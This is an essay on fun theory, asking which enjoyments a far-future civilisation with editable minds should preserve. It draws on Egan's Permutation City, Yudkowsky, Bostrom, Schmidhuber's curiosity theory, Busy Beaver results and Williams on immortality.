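# Which kinds of enjoyment should a far-future civilisation keep and increase?

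## Why the choice of enjoyments arises

Fun theory is the study of what people, or whatever succeeds them, should do for enjoyment once they can meet all their needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published a series of essays under that name in December 2008 and January 2009, now hosted on the discussion site LessWrong. Questions on the site's *Fun Theory* page include how much fun the universe holds and whether anyone would run out of it. Philosophers study the same subject through the theory of well-being, which concerns what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Both groups rely heavily on invented cases because no society has yet faced the choice.

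One such case comes from the science fiction novel *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), in which people outlive their bodies as Copies, computer simulations of a scanned brain and body. A Copy named Peer spends his days at a lathe in a simulated workshop, making table legs. He has 162,329 of them in his warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He arranged to feel this way by running an exoself, a program without consciousness that can adjust the model of his brain. Every few decades, at random, it gives him a new vocation, which absorbs him completely while it lasts. Before the table legs, he read every higher mathematics text in the library and proved new results in group theory. Earlier still, he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction, and then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, staging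 most of them with puppets as cast and audience.

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) found the passage horrifying and read it as the story of a mind that had used up everything better. A commenter on the essay replied that the exoself picks at random, and that table legs happened to come after mathematics. The novel supports the commenter's reading.

Kate, another Copy, criticises Peer within the story too. She is one of the few things he has fixed himself to keep caring about. She tells him that his work would bore a factory robot, and asks why he can't let himself tire of things and move on. Peer answers that a narrower choice of vocations would only make him repeat himself sooner, and that her own life, with its decades of aimless depression, is just as much a setting she has chosen. When she says he will eventually repeat himself anyway, he offers a proof that he need not, because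 he could contemplate the number one for a century, the number two for the next, and so on, enlarging his mind whenever the numbers grew too large for it, though he adds that he never proposed to do this.

It is unclear what, if anything, is wrong with Peer's life. He isn't unhappy, and nobody forces him to work at the lathe. The legs he carves are useless to anyone else, but so was his group theory, which no other mathematician will ever see. The objection that carving is too trivial for such a mind doesn't apply to the operas. Anyone who objects to how Peer acquired his satisfaction must also object to the mathematics, because the exoself installed that passion by the same method. Peer comes to regard himself as an endless series of people, joined by a thin thread of memory. In *Attempting Immortality*, a study of the novel, Farnell (2000) suggests that he may have crossed from changing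 himself into dying, in which case there may be no single life to judge.

### A solved world and an editable mind

Two conditions have to hold before anyone could be in Peer's position. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) uses "solved world" for a future in which technology can do every practical task better than people can, so that no result depends on human effort. This goes further than the end of paid work. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains the difference through Bostrom's terms "shallow redundancy" and "deep redundancy". Under shallow redundancy, machines do the jobs, but people still have reason to exercise or study. Under deep redundancy, those reasons disappear too, because tiny robots condition the body during sleep and brain editing supplies knowledge. According to The Independent's account of the book, even leisure becomes redundant once implants can produce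 pleasure or satisfaction without the person having to move.

A solved world would not satisfy every wish. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. No amount of growth can satisfy both, but the world still counts as solved because neither could get any closer to that goal by working. In the same interview, he compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, because tasks such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth hold a life in shape from outside. Without these necessities, people would need other reasons to spend their time one way rather than another, and whether they enjoy it would matter much more.

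The other condition is a mind that can change what it enjoys. Bostrom expects human nature to become malleable along with everything else, and told the interview series The Creative Process that people would then have to think "from the ground up" about what brings value to the world. Egan imagines an extreme case. In an earlier episode, Peer edits out any desire for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, then climbs down the face of an endless skyscraper. He climbs as "a happy Sisyphus" and cannot get bored, because he has switched off boredom too.

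People ordinarily treat boredom as a sign that they have had enough of something, and lasting enjoyment as a sign that it is worth doing. These signs are unreliable even now, and they are close to worthless for someone who can set his own boredom and enjoyment at will. An observer can infer from Peer's contentment how he configured his exoself, but almost nothing about whether making table legs is worthwhile.

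The problem would be milder if only one of the two conditions held. People with fixed tastes in a solved world could find out by trial what they tire of. For editable minds in a poor world, the obvious policy would be to enjoy whatever work needs doing. When both conditions hold, neither fixed tastes nor necessary work settles the choice. A review in Arena Magazine argues that it is a fantasy to picture people in a solved world with the desires of the African savanna, since anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change. The reply on the LessWrong page is that people can judge any change only by their present values. They might discard bloodlust on reflection and keep curiosity, but both decisions would rely on values they already hold. The reply seems right about where the choice has to start, but it leaves open where a long series of changes, each acceptable to the mind that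 makes it, would end.

### Four contrasts

People who complain about Peer tend not to distinguish between several features of his work. An enjoyment may be simple or complex, depending on how much structure there is to take in. It may be repeated or new, depending on what the person has already experienced. It may be easy or difficult for them, and they may be passive or active in it.

Complexity, novelty and difficulty are separate properties of an activity. Someone who has heard Bach's *St Matthew Passion* every spring for forty years enjoys something very complex but thoroughly familiar, while a first mouthful of mango is new and quite simple. Holding a plank for five minutes is very simple, but most people can't do it, and rereading a detective story with a tangled plot is complex but restful. Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to distinguish difficulty from novelty. A beginner who solves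 a scrambled cube for the first time discovers, among other things, that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave nearly all the rest in place. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but the beginner has already made that discovery.

Of the distinctions between enjoyments, active versus passive is the one people most easily confuse with difficult versus easy. Shelling peas is active but takes no mental effort, while someone who listens closely to an unfamiliar string quartet is working hard but producing nothing. Bostrom draws a similar distinction on Clearer Thinking, where he treats raw pleasure, the contemplation of beauty or truth, and the pursuit of a chosen goal as separate elements that a future life might combine. However rich contemplation is, it doesn't require the person to do anything.

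By these measures Peer's carving is active, simple and repeated, and presumably easy after so much practice. Even "repeated" is open to argument, because whether two experiences count as the same depends on how finely one describes them and how much of the difference the person notices. Peer defends himself to Kate by pointing to the wood, the grain and the texture, which vary from piece to piece. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* imagines a carver with a complete theory of table legs who finds something crawling in the 89,402nd piece of wood and has to start the theory again.

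### What three theories of well-being would ask about Peer

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sets out the standard cases for each.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by its duration and intensity, so a hedonist of his kind would ask how strongly Peer enjoys the lathe, for how long, and whether another setting of the exoself would give him more pleasure. It wouldn't matter that the work would bore anyone else. In a well-known test of this view, a soul must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the barely sentient, faintly pleasant life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. If only duration and intensity count, the oyster's life must be the better choice if it is long enough.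 Some people accept this conclusion, but many reject it. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by also counting the quality of pleasures, and he let people who know both kinds judge which is higher. Peer knows both group theory and carving, and he prefers carving. But his exoself fixed that preference for him, so it is hard to see what his judgement could show.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. One motive for the view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfect illusion of any life. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get that wish by hallucinating it. Peer does get what he wants, since he wants simulated table legs and has them. A desire theorist would first ask which of his wants should count. If every satisfied want adds to a life, then planting wants and satisfying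 them is a way to improve it. Derek Parfit described a drug that makes this look absurd. The drug is free and gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong craving for itself every morning, and going without it brings suffering. Theorists can deal with the drug by giving priority to wants about one's life as a whole, but this gives them no reason to fault Peer's life, because he wants his whole life to run on random vocations. Counting only informed desires does not obviously help either. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers conclude that grass-counting is the best life for her, and others find this incredible. Peer differs from her mainly because he arranged for software to give him his desire.

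Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person, and that their value does not consist merely in pleasure or satisfied desire. They would first ask what Peer's life contains. His carving years look poor because he learns little and has not seen Kate for almost a decade. His life as a whole looks much better because it includes new mathematics and an understanding of consciousness, so the verdict depends largely on whether one judges those years or the whole life. Perfectionists, who explain the items on the list as ways of perfecting human nature, have a further problem with Peer because his nature is largely the result of his latest changes to himself.

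Objective lists are usually criticised as élitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hybrid theorists respond that the items benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. An editable mind can easily meet that condition. When Peer grumbles about having to sit through a political meeting, Kate points out that he could always choose to be glad he is there.

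### Why cost matters even in abundance

Peer's habits take nothing from anyone else, but only because of a plot device. By the time Peer is making table legs, Egan has housed him in a computer that grows without end, in a universe "without death or scarcity", and Peer's small share of the machine grows with it. In earlier chapters, Copies on Earth in 2050 buy processing time on an open market, and when a weather-control project buys up the supply, Peer's simulation stops for more than ten hours. Peer doesn't mind, since a Copy in a private world doesn't notice the gap. Farnell observes that a Copy's existence depends on money: the wealthiest run seventeen times slower than flesh-and-blood people, and the poor run slower still.

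He faces trade-offs even in the endless machine. He would have liked to grow his pine trees from individual simulated atoms, which he thought the most elegant method. But the computation would have slowed him so much that he would have fallen far out of sync with Kate, so he settled for approximate rules at the level of the cell.

No real civilisation could count on a computer that grows for ever. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter digest of Bostrom's book, notes that limits would remain even at technological maturity, the stage at which control over nature is near its maximum. The matter and energy within reach would be finite, so whatever one mind used for its operas would be unavailable for a second mind, a longer life or a richer experience of some other kind. How much each use displaces depends on how much energy it takes. Finite resources also limit novelty. Peer reflects that in a machine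 with a finite number of states he would, in a finite time, have been everything he could possibly be.

A civilisation with limited resources therefore has to rank its enjoyments, or at least divide resources among them, and writers have defended several policies. Yudkowsky favours activities that grow more complex along with the minds that pursue them. Defenders of repeatable pleasures hold that a good meal or a loved piece of music can please indefinitely if the occasions are suitably spaced. A thoroughgoing hedonist would turn the available resources into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom gives a large place to games and other self-imposed goals whose rules forbid technological shortcuts. Others would divide the resources among several kinds of enjoyment. One reason, given on the LessWrong page, is that maximising a single human value neglects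 all the others.

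## Enjoyment that grows in complexity

Yudkowsky first argued for ever more complex enjoyment in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an essay on his own website. He was answering people who hoped to live for thousands or millions of years and feared they would be bored. He wanted only to describe one kind of activity that would never run out, and that people could enjoy without switching off their boredom as Peer did. He chose solving a complex, novel problem that divides into subproblems, which divide again. He allowed that there may be other kinds of inexhaustible fun.

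Yudkowsky saw two threats to this activity in an advanced mind. The first is that the mind might inspect its own workings and find only mechanical steps. He imagines a woman called Carol who carries out by hand, one symbol at a time, the computation that makes up a superintelligence having fun. Carol would soon be bored, because her steps hardly vary and she can't see the larger pattern they form. His solution is to design the mind so that its repetitive lowest-level operations never bore it, much as nobody tires of the work their visual cortex does. The second threat, which is harder to solve, is that the mind might generalise so well that every problem looked like one it had already solved. He returned to this threat in *Complex Novelty* and again in *Continuous Improvement* (2009).

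### Why learning uses up fun

According to Yudkowsky, a novice who works out how to solve the Rubik's Cube also learns about parity, search and impossibility, along with short sequences of moves that swap a few pieces. As a child, he tried to solve one Cube on and off for months before a library book helped him discover that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it in a position that no moves could solve.

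Lessons of this kind carry over to other puzzles, so a 4×4×4 Cube, or even a four-dimensional one, would teach the same solver much less, because the solver already knows about parity. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," Yudkowsky writes, since an insight is valuable for making later problems easier. The ordinary Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, but a handful of lessons covers them all, so a solver learns everything needed long before seeing every position. To keep learning from the Cube, the solver has to set a different challenge, such as looking at a cube only a few turns from solved and trying to reverse exactly those turns.

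Smarter minds generalise sooner, so they get through any problem faster. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person. If this were intelligence's only effect, it would be a handicap, and Yudkowsky jokes that by that logic Peer should become so stupid that every table leg is a new challenge.

But a chimpanzee can't take up the Cube at all. A mind enjoys problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it. As it learns, some problems become too easy, while others that were out of reach become merely very hard. Group theory is easier to invent after solving the Cube. Yudkowsky thinks a larger or better-designed brain continues this process, because some ideas won't fit in a smaller one. He uses the term "Fun Space" for the activities that a given mind could find worthwhile and hasn't yet exhausted. The human Fun Space seems to be larger than the chimpanzee's, even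 though people tire of each activity sooner.

Ordinary experience supports the first part of this argument. Most people who have mastered a puzzle know that it loses its appeal, and quick learners tire of easy problems first. The claim that smarter minds gain more than they lose has much less support, since it depends on one comparison, between people and apes, which Yudkowsky extends upwards without limit. Yudkowsky notes that Egan seems to believe instead that humans can understand anything that can be understood. If Egan is right, a larger brain would solve the same kinds of problem faster but no new kinds. The comparison with apes can't settle this, because humans would have the same advantage over apes if they had just crossed the last threshold of understanding.

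### How large Fun Space might be

Yudkowsky also notes that a pattern of N bits can take 2^N forms, so each added bit doubles the number of problems a mind could represent. Ten bits allow 1,024 problems and twenty allow more than a million. Most of these would be no fun because they are too easy, hopeless, or repeats of an earlier lesson. He therefore supposes that Fun Space grows far more slowly, perhaps only as N squared, which gives 100 for ten bits and 400 for twenty. Even at that rate, he argues, Fun Space would hold more than a mind of fixed ability could ever use.

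The arithmetic supports his claim if one accepts the formula. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a paper on curiosity by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, estimates the brain's storage. It assumes 10^10 neurons with 10^4 synapses each and at most 6 bits per synapse, for a total of at most 6 × 10^14 bits. The square of that number is about 3.6 × 10^29. A mind that finished one problem every second would need roughly 10^22 years to finish that many, nearly a trillion times the present age of the universe.

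The formula is a guess. Yudkowsky picked N squared as an absurdly low rate, to show how wide his margin was, but his argument doesn't rule out slower growth or a ceiling. As the Cube shows, the number of problems can grow enormously while the number of lessons stays the same. He would need a lower bound on the number of lessons, and he doesn't have one. In 2002 he wrote that Fun Space seemed to grow exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he didn't have the mathematics to show it. By 2009 he was arguing only that fun grows faster than the number of bits, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and people seem to have much more than four times the fun. He doubted that it grows faster than exponentially.

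A less formal argument in *Complex Novelty* is more persuasive. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine gathering everything people have ever learned, along with every story, game, conspiracy and friendship, and keeping only one copy of each lesson. He doubts that a single human brain could hold the collection without disintegrating, and humanity is still adding to it. Because he removes the duplicates first, he is counting distinct lessons. This is good reason to think that a human-level mind could stay occupied for far longer than a present lifetime, though not for ever.

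How long the supply lasts also depends on how quickly a mind demands more. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky notes that people get used to any improvement in their lives, which is called the hedonic treadmill, and that they notice proportional differences more than absolute ones. They might therefore insist on a fixed percentage of improvement every year. Suppose they want 2 per cent, and the value of a life grows as the cube of the brain's size. Value then rises a thousandfold every 350 years, which requires a brain ten times as large. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so eighty such increases would use them all in about 28,000 years. Someone content with a fixed absolute amount of growth each year could last until the end of the universe, at least in many versions of cosmology.

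A commenter on the post distinguishes boredom from habituation, which this calculation treats as one. Boredom is tiring of the same book after reading it every day, while habituation is no longer being pleased by getting a new book every day. The demand for 2 per cent comes mainly from habituation, which an editable mind might do without. Yudkowsky hesitates over removing it because he thinks this comes close to tampering with boredom. But he concludes that if people drift back to a genetically fixed level of happiness whatever happens to them, they should delete that mechanism without a qualm. Deleting it would not affect his other reason for expecting exponential growth, which is that larger minds form larger memories and need proportionally more room for them.

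### What the Busy Beaver numbers show

Even an enormous Fun Space could be dull. Yudkowsky considers that people might collect every insight as deep as parity, then the shallower ones, until they had nothing left to learn but facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105. His first answer is that any list of known insights must be finite, so a finite list isn't evidence that there are no more to find. This removes a reason for pessimism but gives no reason for optimism, so he turns to a problem in the theory of computation to find one.

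A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a short table of rules. A machine with more states has a longer table. Some machines halt and others run for ever. The nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and halts. No program can compute this number for every n. If one could, we could tell whether any n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

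Yudkowsky suggests that the record-holding machines must keep showing new kinds of behaviour, since no finite summary could cover them all. A mind with infinite time would find an endless sequence of insights, none reducible to earlier ones. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

By 2008 mathematicians had proved only the first four Busy Beaver values, 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed the fifth to be 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, using software to check every step of the proof. They belong to bbchallenge, an online collaboration made up mostly of amateurs. For the sixth value, Yudkowsky quoted a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2879. In June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys raised the bound to 2↑↑↑5, a tower of powers of two whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos (Quanta Magazine, *Busy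 Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, 2025). According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, mxdys's machine is still the champion, and 608 six-state machines, up to equivalence, remained unsettled at the end of October 2026.

One result since 2008 strengthens the analogy. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so nobody can determine the 748th Busy Beaver number within it. Stronger axioms have limits too. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, records a 493-state machine whose behaviour is independent of a system that adds very large infinite sets to the usual axioms. No fixed set of principles can determine every number in the sequence,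 so the supply of new mathematics is in that sense endless.

Even if the supply of interesting problems is endless, they may be rare. The busy beaver proof for five-state Turing machines had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and general-purpose programs settled all but 13. Those 13 are strange enough to please people who enjoy such problems. One runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 seemingly chaotic steps before it enters an infinite loop, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. But a mind that examined the machines in order would find, on average, only one of these in every fourteen million.

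Many of the hard cases also resemble one another. The six-state machine Antihydra almost certainly never halts, but the question is closely related to the unsolved Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Searchers have since found many more machines with the same sort of obstacle. A Russian technology site reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026) that a system built on Google's Gemini model had found and proved compact rules for eleven further six-state machines. These rules, which also resemble Collatz, describe exactly how the machines behave, but nobody knows whether the machines halt. A mind could learn everything in such a pattern and still face an open question that gave it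 nothing more to enjoy.

Something uncomputable may contain no pattern that a mind could learn. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, as the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can compute all its digits, and they look like coin tosses to any learner. Uncomputability therefore doesn't imply endless interest, so Yudkowsky's analogy needs the further premise that some of the unsolved cases will always be neither routine nor hopeless.

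Recent history gives this premise some support. In May 2025 Katelyn Doucette, an undergraduate, found a six-state machine that ranked second only to the record holder and worked by a very different mechanism. Others then re-examined machines of the same class, and the record was broken the next month. A searcher known as Racheline told Quanta Magazine that she does mathematics because it is fun, and that "there will always be something new to do". She speaks for a small, self-selected group, though that group has kept searching for over sixty years.

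The new figures do weaken another of Yudkowsky's examples. In *Continuous Improvement* he imagines a memory card that lists the first 10,000 Busy Beaver machines, and says he could understand a mathematician who valued it above the rest of the observable universe. He adds that nobody could enjoy its contents without unlimited computing power. A commenter guessed that the whole universe, used as a computer, might get as far as the machines with seven states. The bound of June 2025 shows that step-by-step simulation would fail at six states. Clever shortcuts go further, but only a mind with unlimited resources could have the endless sequence of insights.

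### Rewarding the bits a learner saves

Schmidhuber offers an exact account of what lies between the routine and the hopeless. His learner, which may be a person or a machine, stores its whole history of actions and perceptions and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward in proportion to the bits saved. If L(t) is the number of bits it needs at time t to encode a given body of data, the reward for the latest step is

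L(t − 1) − L(t).

The table applies this to data that at first take up 1,000 bits.

| Data | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has just discovered | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| The same pattern, once fully learned | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Schmidhuber illustrates the zeros with an artificial observer that either sits permanently in the dark or faces a screen of white noise. Darkness is completely predictable and noise can't be predicted at all, so the observer learns nothing from either. In 1990 he rewarded his earliest artificial learners for prediction errors. He soon saw that such a learner might fixate on noise, where the errors never stop, so from 1991 he rewarded improvement in prediction instead. He measures a thing's beauty by how briefly an observer can encode it and its interest by how fast that encoding is getting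 shorter, so a face can remain beautiful after it has become boring.

Yudkowsky's argument about learning follows from this definition. The rewards for a fixed body of data add up to the first length minus the last, because the intermediate lengths cancel. The total can therefore never exceed the original 1,000 bits, however long the learner goes on, and only new data can provide more. A quicker learner gets its reward sooner, and a more capable one may also get more, because it can find regularities that a weaker learner would take for noise. Schmidhuber's example is π, whose digits look random to any statistical method although a short program generates them all. A statistical learner earns nothing from a million digits, while a learner that finds the program saves about 3.3 million bits at once and then has nothing more to learn from them.

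The same example shows a flaw in the measure. If the second learner had first collected ten million digits, it would have scored ten times as much for the same idea. The number of bits saved reflects how much data an idea explains, which is only loosely related to how deep the idea is.

It is also doubtful that the measure captures enjoyment. Schmidhuber's theory leaves out the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, and of a song someone loves because it recalls a first kiss, because he traces both to external rewards, which originate outside the brain. Learning can also be unpleasant. A patient who realises what his symptoms have in common has compressed his data, but may feel only dread. The theory is better understood as an account of curiosity, though even for that there was little evidence about people when he wrote. He cited his own grin as he learned to juggle three balls, his daughter's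 when she first stood up, and a 2005 study in which a related measure helped to predict where people look. He proposed experiments in which people would rate their reward as their predictions improved, but had not carried them out.

Yudkowsky had noticed the same gap in 2002, when he asked whether abstract problems could keep anyone going for a million years. He proposed attaching emotional drives to them. His model was eating, whose pleasure comes from taste, smell and chewing rather than in a single burst proportional to the calories. A long-lived mind might likewise feel tension as it neared a subgoal and satisfaction at each stage, with enough variety that the rewarded steps almost never repeated. He suggested bringing in the social emotions through increasingly complex multiplayer games, in which one player could help another achieve something the other badly wanted and couldn't manage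 alone.

Yudkowsky concluded that emotional involvement in an ever-expanding range of novel problems is both necessary and sufficient for inexhaustible fun that a philosopher could accept. He gives no argument that it is necessary, and the claim contradicts his earlier remark that other kinds of such fun may exist. He also concedes that attaching the drive for food to the Rubik's Cube is arbitrary. Peer did much the same when he gave himself a passion for making table legs. Yudkowsky, however, would choose an object from which the mind keeps learning, so his objection to Peer depends on the premise that learning is worth more than the satisfaction that comes with it. Schmidhuber's theory can't support that premise, because it describes what attracts a curious mind, not what is good for it.

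### Which minds can reach which fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to make precise the question of whether fun could run out. They represent each possible mind and each possible piece of information as a string of symbols. Their function fun(x, y) is true if mind x has fun processing information y, and false otherwise. To have fun, the mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and it must either be doing so for the first time (novelty fun) or enjoy the process itself (process fun). A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler already knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, so he may have had process fun when he found a different one. Washing the dishes normally provides neither kind of fun.

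The values of the function form an infinite table with a row for each mind, and a mind has an infinite Fun Space if its row contains "true" infinitely often. Ziesche and Yampolskiy cannot prove that any human has an infinite Fun Space, and they think some almost certainly do not. They point out that technology has greatly expanded what people can enjoy by giving them new experiences and more free time, and they expect this to continue.

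Their definition is too broad to resolve the worry about shallow insights. Taken literally, it makes every accessible piece of new information fun, although they say that many novelties are boring. The product of 845 and 109 would count as fun, as would each of the infinitely many larger products. A mind altered to enjoy everything, including uninterrupted dishwashing, would have "true" in every cell of its row. Schmidhuber's measure handles the arithmetic example better, because a mind that already knows how to multiply saves almost nothing by working out one more product.

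One commenter on *Complex Novelty* extends the worry about shallowness to every problem, arguing that a sufficiently general mind would notice that all classes of problem belong to one class and would then find the next problem as dull as another chair leg. Turing's theorem is a good reply, because it shows that no general method can solve everything in that class. Knowing that Antihydra poses a problem doesn't help to solve it. The mathematics therefore shows that insights need never run out, but not how often a finite mind would find a deep one.

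### When insights can be copied

Another commenter accepts that there is plenty to discover but expects technology to spoil the fun of discovering it. People may one day be able to transfer an insight by copying the relevant brain circuitry from one person to another. Acquiring the insight would then take no effort, and working it out unaided would be a pretence. A discovery would be fun only if it were new to everyone, and the commenter doubts that the universe has enough natural problems for everyone to make such discoveries.

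Some mathematicians already experience a little of this. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, worked for years on a 1965 conjecture about putting a row of objects through every possible order by swapping neighbours. According to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), he first proved it with the help of AI models, in around 150 pages. In September 2026 he asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to start again from scratch, and within a few hours it had produced the two central ideas of a proof that is now fewer than 30 pages long.

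By Schmidhuber's measure, reading the shorter proof is as rewarding as finding it, because the reward depends on how much better the reader can encode the data afterwards. Novelty in Ziesche and Yampolskiy's function is likewise relative to each mind. One of their examples is sightseeing in a new city, which is new to the visitor even if a million people live there. Copying would speed up the pleasures of understanding without removing them.

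The pleasure of being first to discover something is more vulnerable than the pleasure of finding it out for oneself. All the minds in a civilisation share one stock of first discoveries, so each mind's share shrinks as their number grows. Finding something out for oneself requires only that one doesn't look up the answer, as when people do crosswords. Whether that is pretence depends on one's view of difficulties that people choose for themselves.

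Copying may also be less complete than the objection assumes. An insight is useful because it connects to the rest of what a person knows, and Yudkowsky expects that minds would have to grow at some minimum rate to absorb new knowledge without being overwhelmed by disconnected memories. If they had to make those connections themselves, a copied insight would be more like a very good textbook, and they would still have most of the learning to do. If engineers could copy the connections too, he could still reply that minds would move on to each new level after exploring only a tiny fraction of the last, but that reply depends on his estimate of the size of Fun Space.

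## Simple pleasures that can be repeated

Yudkowsky's case for complexity has little to offer people who don't want to keep learning. A LessWrong user called MrMind defended such people in a "formal request" to the site's other members, who he thought were the most likely to build a beneficial AI. He asked them to make sure he could always do certain activities whose enjoyment doesn't depend on growing challenge, which he called "natural wireheadings". Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, whereas his pleasures come from doing something. His list includes sex, eating and drinking, dancing, wood-carving, running, laughing in company, listening to pop or metal, resting when tired, scratching an itch and the relief of emptying one's bowels. He claimed the right to determine his own fun, and said he would consider any future without these things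 a dystopia.

People who defend simple pleasures may mean that a good future would allow them, that every good life would include some, or that such pleasures should fill most of the future. MrMind asked only that he be allowed them himself. He told one critic that he didn't mind other people choosing a more complex existence, so long as he could refuse it.

### Replies to the request

Several commenters thought MrMind had nothing to worry about. One said that any real utopia would let people choose their own fun, but that he probably wouldn't want to keep scratching itches for long. MrMind answered that he might, and asked the commenter not to build that scepticism into an AI. Another said that a friendly AI would respect his preferences anyway, while an unfriendly one would ignore his request. MrMind replied that he was addressing the people who would build the AI. He thought the site's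 usual theory of fun was dangerously narrow, and that people who held it might forget how much others' preferences differ. His worry is sensible, because designers can leave out things they don't object to.

Other commenters pressed MrMind on what he valued. One, muflax, imagined a cybernetic body that never itches but has a part that needs occasional attention, and tending to it feels even better than scratching. Another proposed attaching the old feelings to new activities, so that looking up a fact would feel like scratching an itch and exchanging ideas would feel like sex. MrMind rejected this because he wanted to keep the existing links between his brain states and the outside world, with his body in between. A hedonist would have no reason to refuse, since the substitutes would feel at least as good.

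Few people would want everything on MrMind's list. One commenter would gladly give up digestion, and didn't mind MrMind keeping his bowels as long as nobody else had to keep theirs. The commenter would let MrMind have the items on his list, but denied that they belong in every good life.

Being allowed to keep simple pleasures may also help less than MrMind hoped. He feared that a richer existence would make them meaningless, even if nobody took them away. The commenter muflax, who otherwise disagreed with him, had noticed something similar and deliberately never learned to cook so that cheap food would keep tasting good. If refined tastes spoil plain ones, a person could still have every simple pleasure available but no longer enjoy any of them. Someone able to edit their own mind could protect their taste for bread and cheese, but only if they thought to do so before losing it.

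### Table legs and the demand to learn

Some readers of *Complex Novelty* also defended Peer's carving of table legs. Yudkowsky had written that he could see himself carving one leg, if there was something non-obvious to learn from it. One reader asked whether he wouldn't go on to carve four, so that he had a table. The same reader wanted some respect for the pleasure of doing things without having to justify the educational value of each, and pointed out that artificial bliss is not the only alternative to a life of study. Another knew a mathematics professor who had made many archery bows and apparently still enjoyed it.

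Some defences accept Yudkowsky's standard and try to meet it. One reader proposed that Peer could pursue perfection. Even if he carved flawless legs every time, he could never be certain that his craftsmanship was perfect, so each new leg would be a further test. Another reader gave a mathematical argument that repetition can go on teaching. Let t stand for whatever the carver doesn't know about the wood, and let p(x | t) be the chance of a result x if t is the truth. Once the carver has seen x, the probability of seeing it again becomes

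E[p(x | t)²] / p(x),

where E is the average over everything t might be. This is never less than p(x), the probability before the first observation, and it is greater whenever t makes a difference to x. The carver has therefore learned something by seeing the same thing twice.

The argument is valid, but the amounts soon become tiny. If the carver starts by treating every frequency of sound legs as equally likely, the first sound leg raises the probability that the next will be sound from 1/2 to 2/3. After 162,328 sound legs in a row, one more raises it by about one part in 26 billion, which is too little to be anyone's reason for carving.

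Readers who reject the standard outright have a better case, since the professor's enjoyment of his bows doesn't seem to depend on discovering anything. One of them couldn't picture a utopia in which no one ever whittles, but also thought that a world without complex novelty would be lacking. This view requires that someone whittle, not just that people be allowed to, but it doesn't require any particular person to do so.

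### Williams on an endless life

All these defences assume that a simple pleasure stays enjoyable when it is repeated. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against that assumption in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, whom Williams calls EM, whose father tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. She is now 342 and, as Williams tells it, has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and emotionally cold, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

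Williams thought this would happen to anyone, and that EM's circumstances were not to blame. He distinguished conditional desires, which assume that one will be alive, from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting enough to eat while one lives is conditional, whereas wanting to bring up a child or see the world is categorical. He thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were really oneself, and if it offered some hope of satisfying the categorical desires one has now.

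He then considered whether EM's character stays fixed or changes. If it stays fixed and her experiences repeat, she is bored, because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. If it stays fixed but her experiences vary endlessly, they must happen to her "without really affecting her" (quoted in *Is immortality desirable?*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes), so she is detached from her own life. If her character changes, she has no clear way to judge her later aims by her present ones, and so no clear reason to look forward to a life with those aims.

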